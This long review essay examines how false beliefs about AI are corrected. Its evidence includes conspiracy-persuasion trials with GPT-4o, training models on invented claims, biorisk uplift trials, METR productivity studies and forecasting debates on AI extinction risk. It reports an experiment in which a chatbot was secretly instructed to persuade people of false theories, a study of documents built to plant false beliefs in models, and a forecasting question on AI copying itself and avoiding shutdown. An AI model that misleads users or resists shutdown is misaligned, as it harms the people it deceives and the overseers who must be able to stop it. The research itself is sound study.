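In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, Baum (2018) concluded that preventing false beliefs about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in all major respects, deserves more effort than correcting them. He drew on research on false beliefs about climate change, where people often keep relying on a claim after accepting that it is wrong. To prevent errors, he proposes briefing prominent people before they speak about the subject, damaging the reputations of those who spread falsehoods, and steering the press towards constructive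 debates. For errors that have already spread, he suggests building and publicising agreement among experts, warning audiences in advance about misleading claims, and explaining why a claim is wrong instead of only saying that it is.

The first proposal fits the TaskRabbit case well, because a few prominent speakers took the story to very large audiences, and they could have learned the rest of it from a ten-minute conversation with one of the testers. Penalties to reputation are riskier. They would discourage careless papers like the one on ransomware, but they would also discourage people from raising alarms that might turn out to be true, and critics would have to decide who deserved punishment before the facts were settled. Milton made a stronger version of this objection to licensers. The easiest prevention avoids these risks. If the GPT-4 system card had included two more sentences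 on the prompt and the hint, people who copied the passage would have copied them too.

### Chatbots as carriers

More and more people check claims by asking a chatbot, which could deliver a correction to someone who would never visit a fact-checker's website but could also repeat the error. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. Each person then discussed the theory with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had secret instructions to argue either for or against it.

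| Version of GPT-4o | Average change when it argued for the theory | Average change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.8 points | −11.2 points |

In the first two versions, the chatbot was not clearly more persuasive on average when it argued for the truth. People rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger and came away trusting AI more. But very large changes of mind were more often towards the truth. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 8% when it argued in favour.

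Instructing the model to be accurate helped. About 15% of the time it no longer really argued for the theory, and when it did argue for it, it persuaded people less. An automated check rated its claims as accurate as those of the chatbot arguing the other side, but it still persuaded people somewhat by selectively disclosing true facts that misleadingly supported the theory.

The most encouraging result is that people readily accepted correction. Everyone whom the chatbot had misled was then told of the deception and had a second conversation, in which the AI refuted the false claims one by one. With the safeguards removed, belief fell by 17.7 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. This correction came immediately, addressed the specific claims people had heard, and reached everyone who had been misled. Corrections in ordinary life almost never meet these conditions, and the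 experiment did not test what people believed weeks later.

Chatbots may also learn false claims from their training text, even when the claims are labelled as false. Cdr.cz's *AI si zapamatovala nesmysl lépe než upozornění, že jde o lež* describes a 2026 study of this effect, which the researchers call "negation neglect". They wrote thousands of realistic documents containing six invented claims, for example that the singer Ed Sheeran won the Olympic 100 metres in 2024, and used them to train several models further. One of these, a Qwen model, accepted the claims 2.5% of the time before the training and 92.4% afterwards. When the documents included explicit warnings that the claims were untrue, models still accepted them 88.6% of the time. Adding the real winner's name lowered the rate only to 39.9%.

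Putting the denial inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", worked much better. Retractions often use the form that failed, in which the denial is separate from the claim. The society's notice about the drone, for example, is on a page that still contains the whole story. The experiment exaggerates the danger in one respect, because its models were trained on a large number of documents about a handful of claims. In ordinary training, a model that is exposed to the drone story will also be exposed to many articles that flatly deny it.

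Chatbots that search the web can find a correction published after their training. From February 2026, Full Fact asked ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Google's Gemini about false claims just before publishing its own articles on those claims, and asked again afterwards. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. For example, most of the models treated an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair flight as real.

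Once the fact checks were online, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right, and several cited the charity's articles in other answers. On a fake image of the Earth from the Artemis II mission, one Gemini model and Grok corrected themselves, while two other Gemini models did not. Grok withdrew an invented quotation from New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly denied that he was the mayor.

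The 39 errors are a count, not an error rate, and Full Fact chose claims that were already misleading people. OpenAI and Google both objected that it had used a developers' connection instead of the products most people use, and Google said its consumer website debunked the same claims when the company tried them. That is a fair objection to treating the errors as typical, but Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact checks were already available. The trial is more useful for showing that a chatbot can pass on a correction within days, though it still depends on someone to check the claim and publish the result first.

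### Whether people are too gullible to correct

Some psychologists think studies like these make people look more foolish than they are. Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are quite good at rejecting messages that conflict with what they know, and that attempts at mass persuasion mostly fail. Costello and colleagues acknowledge this view and note that people respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones. Their experiment is a hard test of it, because they picked theories that each participant already found half believable and gave the chatbot up to ten exchanges to make its case. Exposure is also very uneven, with 1% of the Twitter users studied by Grinberg and colleagues (2019) accounting for 80% of exposures to fake news sources during the 2016 American election.

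This reply holds for many wild rumours, and it is a good reason not to read the Twitter figures as a measure of false belief. It applies less well to claims about AI. Mercier's argument depends on people having some knowledge to test a message against, and few people know what GPT-4 could do in 2023 or how ransomware gangs work. They have to judge the source instead, and the sources in these episodes were an Air Force colonel, a developer's own safety report, Apple and MIT. The European Central Bank analysts weren't gullible to rely on a study that two eminent economists had praised. More suspicion would have protected them only if they had also distrusted a good deal of sound research.

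Corrections seem to fail more often because people haven't heard them than because people are gullible. In the conspiracy experiment, corrections worked once people heard them. Congress's researchers could not have heeded MIT's warning, because MIT had not yet given it. Most scholars who cite a failed study without mentioning the failure probably don't know about it. To judge whether a published correction shows that openness has worked, it helps to check whether any of the most widely read sources that repeated the original claim now carries the correction.

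## Judging evidence that ages: biological risk and programmer productivity

Some false beliefs about AI come from studies that were sound and fairly reported. Readers still apply the results to newer, better systems than the ones the researchers tested. This has happened with research on whether chatbots help beginners make biological weapons, and with a trial of whether AI makes experienced programmers faster.

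### The warnings of 2023

In 2023 researchers and AI companies reported that chatbots would answer questions useful to someone planning a biological attack. Anthropic had experts spend more than 150 hours trying to get such answers from its models. It concluded that a model without safeguards could help an attacker more than the internet alone, and that the extra help was probably small but growing fairly fast. Dario Amodei told Congress there was a substantial risk that within two or three years AI would supply all the knowledge attackers were missing.

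In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), an anonymous blogger called 1a3orn examined the evidence for such warnings by following up every citation on biological risk in one policy paper. The paper argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release with their weights. 1a3orn wanted evidence that chatbots supply information people can't easily find elsewhere, and that a lack of information is what stops attackers. The best citations were to Anthropic's statements, but outsiders couldn't see the data behind them. The others rested on a single experiment that had no comparison group using only a search engine, so readers couldn't tell what the chatbots had added.

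The citations were public, so one blogger could trace them to their source, and Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that a number of AI researchers shared the post. Researchers who had run a similar experiment conceded that, without a comparison group, their experiment didn't show that the open models of the time increased the risk, but they stood by their warning about later models. The blogger's critique also weakens the policy paper less than the post's title suggests, because the paper stated in a note that it was not calling existing models too dangerous.

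### Two studies with a comparison group

In January 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study with a comparison group. Twelve teams of three people played attackers and wrote plans. Four teams could use only the internet, and eight could also use one of two chatbots. After seven weeks, experts scored how workable each plan was. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference to the scores, which means chance could easily explain the gap. According to DailyAI, no team produced a plan that would have worked.

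Later that month OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). OpenAI had 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answer research questions, and let half of each group use GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 points for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI described the effect as "at most a mild uplift".

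Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither study was conclusive. With more participants, the same differences could have been significant. Walsh also wrote that OpenAI's results would have been significant without the statistical correction it applied. Researchers often make such corrections when they run many comparisons, because a few will look significant by chance, but critics disputed whether this one was appropriate. RAND had added a team with long experience of chatbots, and that team scored almost twice as high as the comparable teams. Its members were also good at interpreting academic papers, so it's unclear how much the chatbot contributed to their score.

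Mouton and colleagues wrote that they had not measured how far the summer 2023 chatbots fell short of being useful to an attacker. OpenAI warned that its study could detect only very large effects. Coverage could easily leave out these cautions. A newsletter article, *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, called the additional risk "negligible". Other headlines overstated the danger. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) quote one from Vox warning that ChatGPT could make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy".

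By June 2025 OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the high-risk level for biological weapons in its own safety rules, according to Fortune (2025). That December, RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, in which Brent and McKelvey (2025) reached the opposite conclusion from RAND's 2024 study. They judged that three models from 2024 could already guide motivated users. These models were newer than those in the earlier study, but Brent and McKelvey also assessed the models' answers in conversation and had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from better models and how much from a less demanding test. In August 2026 RAND published nine strategies for reducing the danger, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). The 2024 study therefore no longer represents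 RAND's view of AI.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Someone who can write a plan may still be unable to carry it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested what beginners could do in a real laboratory. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that represented steps in making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the chatbots' safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group it came from.

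The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so.

Too few people succeeded in either group for these figures to show that chatbots don't help. If chatbots doubled the odds of success, we would expect about five successes in the internet group and nine or ten in the chatbot group. Luck alone commonly moves each of these counts by two or three, so a trial of this size could easily miss the difference. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They had planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group would succeed.

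The wide margin of error is also a reason for caution. The chatbot group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with chatbots either reducing success by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half. "No significant difference" means that the data don't rule out zero effect, and here they don't rule out a large benefit either.

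The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that chatbots make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. People with chatbots also tended to get further before they gave up or ran out of time. A larger share of the chatbot group than of the other group reached each of the steps the researchers monitored, except for one of the 22. The researchers chose the combined analysis after the trial, so its estimate is weaker evidence than the main result would have been with more successes.

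The upper end of that range counts against the view that the chatbots of mid-2025 made ordinary beginners many times more likely to succeed. The researchers had surveyed specialists and experienced forecasters, who expected 27% of the chatbot group to complete the core tasks, about five times the share that did. The trial therefore corrected an overstated risk, at least for the average beginner. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case, which depends on the most skilful and persistent users. 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

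Chatbots helped beginners much more with work at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology questions and computer-based problems, and those with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Most of the chatbots were about the same age as those in the laboratory trial, so newer technology can't explain the difference in results. More likely, chatbots are better at answering questions than at teaching people to work with their hands. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

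### What developers report about newer models

The laboratory trial began to age while still running, because AI companies kept releasing newer models. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the last session.

In 2026 Anthropic made stronger claims about its newer models. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*, the company found in its own tests that Claude Fable 5 could give a would-be maker of biological weapons "significant uplift". MCNAIR notes in an outside review of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with only basic technical backgrounds. The company now focuses on whether its models can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work.

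The summaries of Anthropic's system cards often rate a new model by comparing it with another one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes overall that the model does not go beyond the company's most capable one. The card for Claude Opus 5, issued two months later, makes a similar comparison with Fable 5. To learn how much the new model could help an attacker, readers have to look up the assessment of the older one.

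These reports don't contradict the laboratory trial, because they concern later models and a different kind of evidence. Anthropic's decision to treat a model as dangerous is a precaution and doesn't measure how many beginners succeed at laboratory work. Developers have published little evidence on that question. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found that Anthropic was the only one of seven developers to have published a trial in which people used its model for such work. The groups in that trial had eight to ten members, who spent up to two days writing a plan. MCNAIR urges Anthropic to run larger human trials.

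Quoting the 5.2% to dismiss the warnings of 2026 means relying on results from models that Anthropic has since replaced several times. These reports also don't show that beginners can now complete the laboratory work. Repeating Hong and colleagues' trial with current models would test both positions fairly.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

METR's trial of programmers was much closer to the state of the art when it came out. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* appeared in July 2025 and covered AI tools from February to June of that year. Sixteen experienced programmers listed tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

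Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research* that the programmers themselves thought AI was speeding them up. This cast doubt on earlier measurements of AI's benefits that relied on asking programmers.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that, with AI, tasks took the original programmers 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. Neither result rules out zero effect, because the confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the original group and from 15% less to 9% more for the new one. METR thinks programmers probably gain more from AI than they did in early 2025, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

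The second trial went wrong because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of those METR surveyed said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done that way. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, so they had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

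A trial can miss a benefit of AI if programmers hold back some of their tasks. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI cuts four of them to two hours each but makes no difference to the other six. AI then cuts the total from 100 hours to 68, a saving of 32%. But if the programmer keeps those four tasks out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand, the researchers see only the other six and conclude that AI saves no time.

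METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low for these programmers, though nobody can say by how much. An outside analysis of the same data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found effects ranging from a 5% to a 25% speedup depending on the task and the programmer. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, fixed tasks, and trials that assign each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI. In May it published a survey, and METR (2026) calls surveys a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence. METR has good reason to be cautious about surveys, since its first trial showed how wrong programmers can be about their speed.

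### How people still use the 19%

The February update reached some readers late and misled others. In *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, Birchtree's blogger remembered the original figure as having been "all over the place", but found the update only some time after it came out. Bowley wrote in April to correct posts claiming that METR had now demonstrated an 18% improvement. Those posts had replaced an outdated estimate of a slowdown with an estimate of a speedup that METR did not consider reliable.

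*Vibe Coding*, an academic review of AI-assisted programming published in August 2026, still featured the slowdown prominently. It says the follow-up left the original group's result "essentially unchanged", although METR's estimate for that group had gone from 19% more time to 18% less. The reviewers may have compared the sizes of the two numbers and missed the change of sign, since they also describe the new recruits' 4% as a much weaker effect. They did repeat METR's warning that the evidence was very weak, but a reader who trusts the review will believe that METR retested the same programmers and found them still slower.

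The update does not justify assuming that AI now makes programming teams much more productive. *Vibe Coding* also cites a panel of 22,000 programmers, monitored by Faros AI, in which individuals were still getting more done in May 2026. But code review time, bugs per programmer and the number of incidents had all grown several times faster than those gains. A programmer who finishes sooner may be leaving more work for colleagues, which METR's measure of the time spent on each task doesn't capture.

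### How fast a result ages

We can use the pace of AI progress to estimate how outdated a study's models are. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the doubling time of METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete, at roughly four months. At that rate, if a study is published eight months after its tests, time horizons have doubled twice, and the newest models can complete tasks four times as long as the tested models could. For a delay of *m* months, the factor is 2^(*m* ÷ 4).

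Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last laboratory session, which gives a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. METR published its first programmer trial about a month after its tests ended, which gives a factor of only 1.2. But when *Vibe Coding* came out in August 2026, fourteen months had passed since those tests, and the factor had grown to about 11. METR could hardly have published faster, and almost all of the delay came afterwards, while people went on quoting the figure. Even if Hong and colleagues had published on the day of the last session, a reader in August 2026 would still have been reading about models a year old, or three doublings behind.

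These factors are a guide to how much we should doubt that an old result applies to a new model, but they can't be used to predict the result of a new trial. METR's time horizons come mostly from programming and other computer work, and a model that can complete a programming task eight times as long won't make a beginner eight times as likely to succeed in a laboratory. It may not help with manual skills at all.

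Findings that AI failed to help usually go out of date sooner than findings that it helped. If the chatbots of 2025 made novices four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems, better ones will probably help at least as much, unless their developers block such requests. But if those chatbots made no clear difference in a laboratory, later ones might still help.

### What an old result can still correct

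Defenders of older studies can fairly reply that a result remains true of the period it describes. If a company claimed in spring 2025 that AI was already speeding up its most experienced programmers, and based this only on their impressions, METR's trial is a good reason to doubt the claim, and better tools in 2026 don't change that. Similarly, the January 2024 studies remain relevant to the claim that the chatbots of 2023 had already given amateurs a large advantage in planning an attack. They are weak evidence against a small advantage, for the reasons Walsh gave.

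Old results also help us judge forecasters. Amodei's warning in 2023 gave a period of two or three years, so its accuracy depends on what models could do in 2025 and 2026. Hong and colleagues' trial falls near the start of that period and suggests that the average beginner got only modest help in the laboratory. Anthropic's assessments of its later models suggest greater help, but the company is judging its own chief executive's forecast. Without the trial, people could remember the chatbots of 2025 as more dangerous, or more harmless, than they were.

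The findings about people in these studies should last longer than those about particular models. In 2025, programmers misjudged how much AI was helping them, and in 2026 METR still treats such estimates with caution. Hong and colleagues found that chatbots with excellent scores on biology tests were of limited use to beginners doing lab work. Newer chatbots may be more useful, but researchers would still have to watch people work with them to find out.

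This defence works only if people repeat the date along with the result. METR put "Early-2025 AI" in the title of its paper, and Hong and colleagues put "Mid-2025" in theirs, but the Birchtree post describes METR's trial simply as a study showing that developers who used AI tools were 20% slower.

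## Judging whether debate has narrowed disagreement about catastrophic risk

Researchers who doubt an old laboratory trial can repeat it with newer chatbots and have an answer within months. The claim that AI will wipe out humanity by 2100 can't be tested this way, and no result due in the next few years will prove or refute it. If open debate is to correct beliefs about this risk, it must do so mostly through argument. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has run two large tests of whether argument can correct such beliefs.

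### The tournament of 2022

The institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament over four months in 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants were 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 80 superforecasters, people who had predicted world events unusually well in earlier contests. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning.

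The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. A correct forecast of extinction can't be rewarded, so on distant questions they also rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say. This gives people a reason to study their opponents' views, but it can't show whose views are right.

AI experts and superforecasters stayed far apart in their estimates of catastrophic risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert saw a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster saw a 0.38% chance. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% for experts and 2.13% for superforecasters.

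Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find that neither side materially changed the other's views. They think people look for evidence that confirms their opinions when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. As support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only about the distant future, and overestimated how much long-term risk others saw. But a forecaster who puts the risk too low is also unlikely to be proved wrong soon.

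Critics blamed the tournament itself. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk and had too little time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, said he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people. It chose eleven sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. Nine of them were superforecasters. The other eleven, called the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Many in the concerned group were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

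The method was adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an "existential catastrophe", meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

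| Estimated chance of catastrophe | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median estimate rose slightly while their mean fell, so there is no clear sign that they moved towards the other side. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six gave a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments, that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, and another gave no reason.

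Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The groups might have misunderstood each other, expected different events before 2030, expected different events in the longer run, or disagreed about how to reason about the future.

Misunderstanding explains little of the disagreement. At the end, each participant listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists people wrote for their opponents closely matched the ones the opponents wrote for themselves. Both groups knew that the sceptics thought many separate things would have to go wrong, that killing every human is hard, and that the case for danger was mostly theoretical. Both also knew the concerned group's main arguments, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. People can summarise an argument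 without appreciating its strength, and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them. But the participants had spent 80 hours on the question, far more than most people ever will.

### What a crux can do

To test whether the groups disagreed because they expected different things by 2030, the project looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's views on the larger question. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 ideas. They made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four.

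Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a good crux. A concerned person puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. The average of the two later estimates, weighted by how likely each is, equals the present one:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

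If she is consistent, the average estimate she expects to hold after the news must equal her current one. If she expected the news to bring her estimate down to 22% on average, she would already have a reason to lower it to 22%. She can't know in advance which way a crux will move her estimate, but she can calculate the average size of the move, which here is 0.20 × 18.8 + 0.80 × 4.7, or about 7.5 percentage points.

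The paper also describes a sceptic who starts at 1%. His crux has a 20% chance of happening too, and would move him to 3.37% if it happens and 0.41% if it doesn't. Suppose both people have the same event in mind.

| | Concerned person | Sceptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 25% | 1% | 24 |
| If the event happens (20% chance) | 6.2% | 3.37% | 2.8 |
| If it doesn't (80% chance) | 29.7% | 0.41% | 29.3 |

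In one case out of five they nearly agree, with a gap of 2.8 points, but in the other four the gap widens to 29.3 points. The average gap is still 24 points (0.20 × 2.8 + 0.80 × 29.3).

The numbers in the example are not special. Let *p* be the probability that both people give the event. Let *a* and *b* be their present estimates of catastrophe, *a*₁ and *b*₁ their estimates if the event happens, and *a*₀ and *b*₀ their estimates if it doesn't. If both are consistent, then:

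*a* = *p* × *a*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *a*₀

*b* = *p* × *b*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *b*₀

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

*a* − *b* = *p* × (*a*₁ − *b*₁) + (1 − *p*) × (*a*₀ − *b*₀)

The left side is today's difference and the right side is the average difference after the news. Two people who agree on how likely an event is therefore can't expect news of it to bring them closer on average, however much each learns from it. If the news could make the sceptic the more worried of the two, the difference would be negative in that case, and the average size of the difference, ignoring its sign, would be greater than it is today.

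### The best crux

A crux can be expected to narrow a gap in percentage points only if the two people disagree about how likely the event is. Sceptics and concerned participants did disagree about the likelihood of the event in the best crux the project found, which was whether METR or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. In 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant, this question was expected to reduce disagreement more than any other.

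Rosenberg and colleagues call the two people in the pair with the middle result Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, gave a 0.2% chance of catastrophe and a 15% chance that METR would report these abilities. Yael gave 22.9% and 31.5%. If METR reports the abilities, Yael's estimate of catastrophe would rise to 30.5% while Blake's would barely move, widening the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to about 30.3. If it doesn't, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19.2 points.

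If the chance of the finding that would alarm Yael is 31.5%, as Yael believes, the average gap afterwards is 0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2 = 22.7 points, the same as now. Blake puts the chance at only 15%, which makes the average gap 0.15 × 30.3 + 0.85 × 19.2 = 20.9 points. Using a probability between the two, about 22%, and a logarithmic measure of disagreement, Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the crux should close 5.35% of the gap, or about 1.2 points. Most of the expected agreement comes from Yael becoming less worried after years without bad news.

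That figure is for one question. The researchers didn't ask how people would respond to several surprises at once, so the combined evidence that arrives by 2030 could change minds much more. The METR finding alone would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic gave that finding only a 1% chance of happening.

Some popular topics of debate turned out not to be cruxes. The median participant in each group would not change their estimate of AI risk if American economic growth averaged 4% a year until 2030, or if the government required companies to test AI systems before release. Arguments about growth would probably not change the estimates of people like these participants.

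Apart from one question about growth up to 2070, the most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned participants would be much less worried if several leading researchers on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) halved their own estimates, but the median sceptic would not react. On average, news of this kind would widen the gap between the groups.

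### Agreement about the next thousand years

The groups agreed more when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms from AI. These harms included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Chance of at least one of these harms | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
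| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up exactly.)

Both groups also thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve slowly, and that society might decide not to use the most powerful systems widely.

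The 40% and 30% figures support only limited conclusions. The list of harms is broad and the period is a thousand years, so people with quite different fears can arrive at similar totals, and nobody has shown that they can forecast that far ahead. But the answers do correct the caricature that people who doubt AI will destroy humanity must think it will never amount to much.

The explanation based on general outlook is harder to test, but the participants' reasoning supports it. One member of the concerned group observed that sceptics tend to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities. The concerned tend to list the things that must go right for humanity to survive. If each list has four items and someone gives each item a 50% chance, the first method gives a 6% chance of extinction (0.5⁴) and the second gives 94%. Debating any single item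 will barely affect this difference, because it comes from the choice of list.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that both groups accept that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagree about which claims are extraordinary. For the sceptics, it is the claim that humans will die out this century after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, while for the concerned, it is the claim that people can go on living safely beside something much cleverer than they are.

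### Scoring the early forecasts

If one side had a better record on questions with known answers, outsiders might reasonably trust it more on those still unresolved. About three years after the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 of the 172 tournament questions.

Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. On average, across this result and those on three benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcome a 9.7% chance and experts 24.6%.

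The experts did better here, but that should only slightly change a reader's estimate of extinction risk. The experts gave the olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the other group did (8.6 ÷ 2.3), so a reader who began by trusting both groups equally should now give the experts about 79% of the weight. This raises the weighted average of the two extinction estimates from 1.7% to 2.4%. Even this small change assumes that people who forecast AI progress well also judge extinction risk well.

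The institute found no evidence for that assumption. The correlations between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risks were all close to zero. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate across all subjects, though experts were less accurate on some climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Someone who tended to expect rapid change would have been more accurate on the AI questions but less accurate on this one.

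Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that assumed trends would continue. The median of all forecasts was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's, as Condorcet's theorem would suggest for people whose mistakes are partly independent. But many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so they were a poor test of anyone's ability to foresee sudden change.

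More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts put it at 9%. The institute also announced a panel of experts that it surveys repeatedly about AI progress, which should make it easier to see whether they revise their forecasts when results surprise them.

### Why experts disagree

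Other researchers have looked for the causes of disagreement without bringing the opponents together. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work on or study AI and found two clusters of belief. People in one cluster see AI as a tool that its users can always switch off. Those in the other expect advanced AI to develop drives of its own, including self-preservation.

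The least worried people in the survey also knew the least about AI safety research, and 63% of all respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Field suggests starting with better explanations of such concepts. That may well help people who have never met the arguments, but the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration could explain instrumental convergence and remained unconvinced, so ignorance can't be the only reason people aren't worried. Worry could also lead to knowledge, since people who worry about a danger are more likely to read about it. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers who did came through a single fellowship programme.

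Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. For each conclusion, the models listed the supporting premises and sorted them into current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions, and values. The researchers then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones. In 82% of the more than 9,000 pairs, the two conclusions could not both be true.

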